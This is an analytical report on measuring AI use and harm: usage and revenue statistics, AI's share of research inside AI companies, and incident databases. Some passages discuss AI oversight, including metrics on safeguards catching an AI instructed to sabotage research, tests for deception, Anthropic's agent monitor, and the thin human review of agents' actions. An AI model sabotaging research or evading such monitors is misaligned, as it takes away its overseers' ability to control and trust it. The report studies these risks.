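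One company's users are also not a fair sample of everyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that different models attract different groups of people. For the June edition, Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Combining several companies' data would help, but their categories differ. According to a comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic assigns conversations to specific O*NET tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI use broader work activities, and each company uses a different model to sort them.

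### When Claude grades Claude

A more awkward problem is that Claude grades its own work. A model that misses an error when writing a program may miss it again when grading the conversation. This is probably worse on long, difficult tasks. If so, the true decline in success is steeper than the chart shows.

Anthropic checked the ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which it had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. Users who send feedback are unlikely to be typical. The company says the primitives are accurate in direction but should not be taken as exact. The time estimates have better support. METR, one of three outside groups that Anthropic let study its data in 2026, found that Claude's estimates correlated with how long developers had taken. But the correlation would be just as strong if every estimate were double the real time.

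Another of those groups, at Stanford, asked more subjective questions. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations and concluded that 56% of those they could assess involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people, is hard to undo or carries high financial or operational stakes. They had first tested each question on ten public conversations. The rating model initially agreed with human labels 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until it agreed every time.

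Ten conversations are too few to show much, because a rater that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 tries. The researchers also tuned the wording on the same ten conversations. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on the public conversations but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because no one is allowed to read the private conversations. The Stanford result is good evidence that people use AI for more than trivial tasks, but the true share could easily be noticeably higher or lower than 56%.

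Switching the model that rates conversations can also look like a change in user behavior. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Between the last two measurements, Anthropic switched the rating model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such switches usually have modest effects. It had also changed the product in ways that could encourage collaboration. We can't tell from the data how much of the seven-point fall was a real change in how people used Claude.

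### How many people use AI

Usage data are more reliable for estimating diffusion, meaning how widely and quickly people take up a technology, because counting users doesn't require judging whether the AI did a good job.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the global share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports that it reached 18.8% in the second quarter. The US share rose from 31.3% to 33.0%; the second figure comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

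Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling up anonymized data from its own platforms to whole populations, with weak coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Our World in Data also notes that the estimates leave out AI features built into other software. That omission will matter more if people increasingly use AI through office programs without opening a chatbot.

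OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) provides a rough check on Microsoft's figure. It reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. Microsoft's 18.8% of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people is about one billion, so its total for all AI products is no higher than OpenAI's total for one. Microsoft's figure is probably somewhat low, even though some ChatGPT users are under 15 or over 64 and some may have several accounts. Still, the error is likely to be well under a factor of two, which would be a good result for a measurement of capability.

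OpenAI and Microsoft seem to disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up, but both can be right. OpenAI reported a narrowing gap, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising the most in its ranking of messages per person. Microsoft found a widening gap between the richer "global North", at 28.8%, and the "global South", at 16.2%. If use rises from 10% to 12% in one country and from 40% to 44% in another, it is growing faster in the first country, but that country has fallen further behind in percentage points.

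Extrapolating from such data is riskier than describing the present. Anthropic divides each US state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so that a state with exactly its expected share scores 1. It then estimated how quickly the states were moving toward 1:

ln(score now) = β × ln(score three months earlier)

The simplest estimate of β was 0.77. At that rate the gap shrinks by 23% every three months, and 90% of it disappears in a little over two years. But random error makes this estimate too low. A state whose August score was high by chance will usually score lower in November, which looks like convergence. Correcting for this raised β to between 0.86 and 0.89, which lengthens the time to roughly four to five years. The January edition therefore gave a range of two to five years for states to reach equal use. In March, after one more round of data, Anthropic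 raised the range to between five and nine years.

### Revenue

Revenue has an advantage over Claude's success ratings, since customers decide for themselves whether the product is worth the money. It can also be checked against company accounts later. Investors usually quote annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, which reflects recent changes sooner than a yearly total.

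In September 2026, news outlets widely put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) then reported that someone had adjusted the number upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a partner sells $100 of access to a model and passes $20 on to the company that made it, the company can count either $100 or $20 as revenue for the same amount of customer use. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026). A chart of the two headline numbers would show a 29% fall in two months, even though revenue had been roughly flat.

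Quarterly results would have raised doubts about the $70 billion figure. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported sales of $10 billion for July to September. An annual rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI made that much in September, it made only $4.2 billion in July and August together, so sales would have had to almost triple in a month. An annual rate of $50 billion means $4.2 billion a month, which fits a fast-growing company much better.

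Even when companies define revenue consistently, it is a rough measure of how much people use models and a worse measure of what the models can do. If a company halves its prices and customers buy 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months while its newest model was setting records on reasoning tests.

### The delay between capability and use

People take time to adopt even tools that already work. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, about a year after Claude Code's first release. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. Respondents may not be typical of their fields, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

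People also use AI most where it fits easily into existing work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study in which data analysis made up 48% of researchers' Claude Code sessions but an estimated 28% of their working time. The scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important for results than data analysis. Researchers may make little use of AI for ideas because models are bad at coming up with them, or because researchers prefer to do this part themselves. Session counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

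Effects on jobs take longer still. Customer service is a good place to look, because chatbots could answer many routine questions by 2023 and Anthropic sees customer-service work in many automated API workflows. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, or less than 2% a year. Over the same period, even at METR's slower doubling time of seven months, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete would have grown nearly thirtyfold.

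The 5.3% decline in call center employment could understate or overstate AI's effect. Employment had been growing for more than a decade, so the shortfall compared with that trend is larger. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies may have cut jobs for other reasons or moved them abroad. The Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

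If people keep paying for AI to do some kind of work, it can probably do that work, so usage data gives a lower limit on capability. That limit can be well below what AI can do. In early 2024, call center employment was still near its peak, even though chatbots could answer customers' questions. Usage data can't show the upper limit, because finding it requires giving models tasks that hardly anyone trusts them with yet, and those tasks barely appear in the data.

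## Measurements of AI use inside the companies that build it

The people who trust AI with the hardest tasks often work at the companies that make it. They get new models before customers do, and their work is AI research. If AI speeds up AI research, the signs should appear first inside these companies. Outsiders would notice only when a company released a model that had improved more than they expected.

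Some companies' safety policies address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI progress. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that produces two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Benchmark scores can't show whether a company has reached either threshold. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes both thresholds and proposes 14 metrics that would give a better idea.

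### Fourteen possible metrics

| Type | What a company would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Models' scores on AI research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on the same tasks; how often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for deception and other misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
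| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organization | The number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Some of these track how much research AI does, and others whether people can still supervise it. Four are particularly useful for a nowcast.

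To measure **researcher time allocation**, a company would install software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI's output. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. But time can also shift because the company changed its priorities, and the software doesn't record time spent working out an experiment on a walk. It also can't detect that an hour spent checking an agent's code takes more concentration than an hour spent writing it.

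**Compute distribution** is how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, which means running models for its own staff. If internal inference doubles while customers' use stays flat, staff are probably giving more work to AI, but if both double, the company may just have grown. Companies track computing power closely because it costs so much, but they are reluctant to publish the figures. In 2024, many stopped disclosing even how much they use to train their models.

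The **capital share** is the easiest of the four to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A company's capital share, the fraction of its spending that goes to computing for research, should rise as AI takes over work the company used to pay people to do. But it also rises for other reasons. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it spends another $4 billion on a training run, the share rises to 86%, even if AI does no more of the research than before.

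To measure **AI use in high-stakes decisions**, staff would fill in a short survey whenever they approved a step such as a large training run or a release. They would report whether an AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers would also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

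This last metric covers a case that the others could miss. AI might do nearly all the work of research while people still choose the direction, and the pace would then depend on how quickly people could choose well. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI took over that choice too, progress could speed up dramatically while most of the metrics barely changed. They also note that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened, and that outsiders would have trouble checking them. A company worried about regulation could understate its numbers.

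### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) and a second *Research acceleration* report (November 18, 2026). OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
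| The same at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agents' running time per researcher per day, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than OpenAI's researchers. By October, they worked almost six times as many. These numbers measure the work that goes into research rather than its results, since an agent that works all night on a bug adds the same running time whether or not it fixes the bug.

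The dollar figures are even harder to interpret, since they show what a customer would have paid, not what OpenAI spent. The dollar value of the median researcher's use quadrupled while total running time less than doubled. A median and a total can change at different rates, but more expensive models probably account for some of the difference. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI named this as a possible cause, along with changes in model behavior and the surrounding software.

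Success rates are more informative about what the agents accomplish. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. Success rates had generally risen since January, but a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

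The November report therefore gave the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, using an updated method. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring went from 20% to 60% of delegated work, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents.

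Researchers delegate many more kinds of work than that, and a shift on this scale within seven months seems unlikely. OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If the tasks within each group also became harder, the rates could understate how much agents improved. The rise from 23% to 46% is probably mostly real, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it is.

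The September success rates are also uncertain because OpenAI left out tasks with no clear outcome. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 50 were unclear, the published rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Unclear outcomes are common in research, because an experiment can run perfectly and still not answer the question.

Even taken at face value, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is well below what METR's time horizons of about a working week would suggest. Naam uses this gap to argue that benchmarks are misleading. One possible reason for the gap is that agents lack the background knowledge a colleague would have.

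News reports also made the changes sound larger. OpenAI had written that attendance was falling at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work. The hours given for the four-to-eight-hour tasks were an estimate of how long a person would need, but Fortune described them as the time agents had taken.

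OpenAI's data on computing power show how a total can hide an important change. In August, the company moved work on GPT-6 Astra into more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

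### Anthropic's figures

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 90% figure has the same problem as a saturated benchmark. If the share rises from 90% to 99%, the part that people write shrinks tenfold, but a chart of Claude's share hardly changes. We also can't tell from the share who made the decisions. An engineer who describes every function in detail and one who asks for a finished program both end up with code written by Claude.

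Code per engineer has no such ceiling, but it depends heavily on definitions. Anthropic had earlier reported that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That figure and the later one have different baselines, and Anthropic may have counted code or people differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that output grew more than fivefold in a single quarter.

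In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers more than code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale, developed by Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement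 to full autonomy. The resulting index weights each task by human working time. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least "collaborated" on more than 90%.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could come from steady improvement rather than a sudden leap. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that "most of the task" means more than half, and that Claude did 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August. Many tasks would pass the halfway mark at about the same time, so the share that Claude leads would jump even though its contribution to each task grew by only ten percentage points. The real improvement may well have been larger, but the index can't show whether it was.

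Another weakness is that Claude rates its own work, as it did in Anthropic's customer data. But here the researchers who did the tasks work at Anthropic, so the company could ask a random sample of them to rate their own tasks and publish how often they agreed with Claude.

Anthropic's 26% is also not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic estimates the share of all its research work that Claude leads, while OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. A company that delegated only a few easy tasks could score 95% on OpenAI's measure and nearly zero on Anthropic's.

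Anthropic also published figures on supervision. In August, its real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 20,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so most urgent. These figures don't measure how often agents did something harmful that neither system noticed. They do show that Anthropic's staff can look at only a tiny part of what its agents do, and that part will shrink if the agents' work keeps growing faster than the staff.

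### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of research time, and AI makes it *k* times as fast but speeds up nothing else. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − s) + s/k days, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding took half of researchers' time and is now ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because researchers would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of time that coding took. If coding had taken 90% of the time, the limit would be ten times. Because the limit depends on this share, data on how researchers spent their time would be very useful, preferably from before they had AI.

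The formula assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers who coded infinitely fast could finish twice as many projects, which would take only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. So either much of the extra code was unnecessary, or code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher can program ten versions of an idea and test them all instead of thinking carefully about which to try.

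One METR researcher used the eightfold rise to estimate the speed-up, though some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. The simplest version uses a standard economic formula in which code and other work each count for half:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work, because the eightfold rise already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code were a poor substitute, they would have written less of it and spent more time on other tasks.

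The estimate depends more on how useful the extra code is. In METR's early-2025 experiment with programmers, people allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines of code for their tasks, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the 8-fold increase by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the speed-up to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also of little use, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. This correction could be large, because agents make it easy to build things that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart for a single meeting. The METR researcher's central estimate of the speed-up was about 2.5.

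When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. A rough rule for when computing power stays the same is to raise the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55, so researchers working 2.5 times as fast would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

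Applying the same steps to the later 45-fold figure gives a researcher speed-up of 6.7 and an overall speed-up of about 2.8. METR's assessment inside Anthropic put recent progress on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. The estimates are too rough to rule out either figure, but the simplest explanation for the gap is that a line of code is now worth much less than it was in 2024. If so, lines of code will become a less useful indicator as the totals grow.

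OpenAI's figures also show some research activities growing much faster than others. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the November charts, estimated that researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July. Code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's finding that AI had substantially sped up development at Anthropic, reasoning that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

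That conclusion is too strong, because researchers may be running fewer pointless experiments, or larger ones, and a count of experiments would not show either change. OpenAI says its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so even the record number of experiments it reported in August may have come partly from extra hardware. But the flat line is what one would expect if something other than coding, most likely computing power or good ideas, now limits the speed of research.

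Whether AI is starting to help with ideas is therefore more important than how much code it writes. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. That share may understate the agents' influence, since a one-line recommendation can determine how a month of computing is used. In the November interviews, staff said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff still complained about agents' research judgment. If agents did contribute to those insights, the assumption that AI speeds up only coding is beginning to fail, and 1/(1 − s) no longer sets a limit.

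### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Researchers may misjudge how AI affects their speed, so asking them may not be a reliable substitute for these calculations. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

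The slowdown was measured with an earlier generation of tools and is weak evidence about today's agents. The gap between people's estimates and the measured times is more likely to have lasted, because programmers still see how long a task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. Using AI can also feel easier, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and described the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first experiment now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers needed an estimated 4% less. METR thought both figures were probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, which are likely to be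 the tasks where AI helps most. METR decided to redesign the experiment because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

Companies' surveys have no comparison group. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it surveyed 16 of its staff. Their estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and none thought it could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic cited the survey in a risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research.

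METR reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticized the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if all 16 people had said no, a random sample of that size could not rule out that about one in six of the wider staff would have said yes. A bigger sample would fix that, but it would not show whether the majority was right. METR also objected that the report dealt with AI taking over research completely and overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before then.

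METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. By then the model had been available for some time and outsiders had been able to test it, which they can't do while a company is using a model only internally.

OpenAI later asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, rather than how much faster they worked. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone willing to give up 40% of headcount thinks that 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive.

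That is close to Redwood Research's April guess of 1.6 for engineers, which also rested on an imagined trade, and far below the growth in code or in agents' running time. A trade makes people compare AI with something whose value they already know, so their answers are probably more careful than a bare guess at a percentage. But nobody at OpenAI actually had to give up 40% of their colleagues, and a team that had reorganized its work around agents would struggle for the first few weeks without them, even if the agents had added little in the long run.

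## Incident reports as a measure of harm

The main evidence on how much harm AI does comes from incident databases, since test scores and usage data do not measure it. These databases collect cases, mostly from press reports, in which AI hurt someone or nearly did. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that incidents in one such database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. AI may have become more dangerous over those years, but people were also using it more and watching it more closely.

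### From an event to a database entry

In March 2026, someone used what seemed to be an AI imitation of the voice of a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case as Incident 1482 in the AI Incident Database. Before the database could list it, someone had to recognize the scam, suspect that the voice came from AI, and tell others about it, and the story had to reach the press. An editor then had to find the story, accept it and categorize it.

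Most cases probably never reach an incident database. Suppose scammers make 1,000 calls using cloned voices, victims suspect AI in 400 of them, the press covers 20 of those, and editors add 10 to the database. If more people learn about voice cloning and victims suspect AI in 600 calls instead, the database will gain 15 entries at the same rates of coverage and inclusion. That is 50% more entries for the same number of scam calls.

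People also blame AI for things it did not do. In the same month, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly told users that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister was an AI fake. A victim who hears a convincing voice on a bad phone line has even less evidence of whether AI produced it, so many titles in the database include the word "purportedly".

### What the two main databases count

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. According to the database's own account, he wanted AI developers to learn from failures as the aviation industry does. Anyone can submit a report, and editors accept or reject it under a growing set of rules. The database covers events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment.

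The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger and more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which AI led to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm.

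| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the cases | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm and near-harm | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) |
| Size | 1,618 incident numbers assigned by the end of the May–July 2026 batch | About 19,565 entries on December 2, 2026 |
| Recent additions | 1.6 a day | About 33 a day |

Much of the twentyfold difference in pace comes from automation and from counting hazards. In early December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had nine entries dated December 2 at the top of its list. Six were hazards, and five of those were only a person or an agency warning about AI. In one, Elon Musk said that AI could cause human extinction, and in another, the Greek prime minister told students to beware of fake videos. Such entries record public concern, and adding them to a count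 of injuries makes the total hard to interpret.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which a news report counts as an incident only if it identifies who was involved, what happened, which AI system played a part, and either a time or a place. General warnings go into a separate group.

### Duplicates and units

Several articles can describe one event, so a database has to merge them. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, an average of more than four each. The OECD's monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A long-running story can therefore be counted more than once. One of the monitor's entries for December 2 was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which had received final court approval in July, according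 to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

Even with no duplicates, it isn't obvious what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has one number for a scam network that used 15,500 web domains and one for scammers who sent a Florida couple a fake picture of their missing puppy. A second missing-dog scam in Florida has its own number. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether to count one incident or many when a failure recurs, or when one model harms many people in separate places. A complete count still can't measure the amount of harm if it gives the scam network and the puppy scam equal weight.

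### Correcting for late reports

Recent months always look safer than they were, because some reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and correct for it like this:

estimated events = reports so far ÷ share of reports normally received by this point

Suppose a database has 60 reports for last month, and in the past it had received 40% of a month's reports by this stage. The estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.40 = 150 reports. But if journalists and editors have become faster and the share is now 50%, the correct estimate is 60 ÷ 0.50 = 120. An analyst who missed the change would overestimate the total by 25% and might wrongly announce a surge in harm.

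In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated reporting delays for two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an event and a report was 170 days. Using a fitted curve, they estimated that half of the reports came within about 17 days and roughly one in eight came more than a year later, so a few very late reports account for most of the average. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day. Before 2019, it was often several years.

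The latest month's deepfake count was multiplied by as much as five. At that factor, four reports become an estimate of 20, and one more report raises it to 25. Chance therefore affects the estimate most in the newest month, which is the month a nowcaster most wants to know about.

The AI Incident Database's chart of reporting lag covers the time from an event to the first published report. It leaves out the further time before an editor adds the case to the database, which can be long. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least 47 happened before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

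At least 37 of the 148 incidents added from May to July happened in 2025, which helps explain why published totals for that year disagree. TechRound reports an analysis that found 346 incidents in the database for 2025, while Globaia quotes 362 from Stanford's AI Index. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps revising its counts for past years. If the total of 362 is based on when incidents happened, the May–July additions alone raised it by about 10%.

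Editors' choices also affect how quickly the database grows. It assigned 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months and 109 in the three after that, before the count rose to 148. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through local press coverage. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A correction for reporting delays based on past months could not have accounted for this search.

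### The missing exposure figure

Late reports are the easier problem. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harm recorded

Suppose that in one year the use of AI grows by 60%, each use becomes 25% less likely to cause harm, and the share of harmful events that reaches a database grows by 25%. Recorded incidents would then rise by 50% (1.6 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 1.5), the same rate as in Booth's figures, but harmful events would rise by only 20% (1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2).

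Separating these requires knowing the amount of use, which epidemiologists call exposure. For cars it could be miles driven, and for chatbots perhaps conversations. Companies know some of these numbers but rarely publish them in a form that can be matched to the incidents, and nobody knows how many fake videos people make.

As a substitute for a rate of harm, the OECD monitor can show incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events, and OECD finds that this share has declined. But if coverage of AI companies' finances doubles, the share falls even if AI hurts just as many people as before. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same approach to 14 themes and finds coverage rising for some and declining for others. One theme's share can decline only because journalists have become more interested in another.

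### Self-driving cars, where the figure exists

California has data that is missing elsewhere, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and must also report the miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check counts based on press reports against counts from the mandatory collision reports.

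The AI Incident Database matched the DMV data very poorly. It had 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to early 2025, while the DMV data contained 793 collisions. The correlation between their monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

The database's count can wrongly suggest that danger is growing, because it can rise with press coverage even when collisions fall. In October 2023, a self-driving car run by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise stopped operating, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But press coverage surged, so the database's count for self-driving cars was higher in the following six months than in the six before.

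Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents in the database by miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly while the raw count stayed roughly flat. They take this as a sign that wider deployment, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the decline was small enough to be chance, and the incidents came from several places while the miles were all driven in California. The 1.67 figure is also far too low as a collision rate, because the press ignores most collisions. It isn't comparable to the human drivers' rate of roughly 2.1 crashes per million miles, which is based on police reports rather than news stories.

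### Six phases instead of a number

Exact rates of AI harm usually cannot be measured, so Abraham and colleagues propose judging whether each type of harm is starting, growing or settling down, and choosing a response accordingly. Health agencies did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they could not count infections accurately but could often tell which of these stages an outbreak was in.

| Phase | What it means |
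|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases hold steady at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
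| Rare, mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A regulator might only monitor a rare harm but send investigators when a harm is growing rapidly. Whether a harm counts as rare or rapidly growing depends on its rate, though, so the regulator also needs the exposure figure.

Abraham and colleagues first tried to assign the phases by formula, using the level and recent trend of the counts. The formula gave the press-based and DMV data the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. It also never classified self-driving incidents as "rare". More than half of the months had no incidents, so even one incident made a month worse than average.

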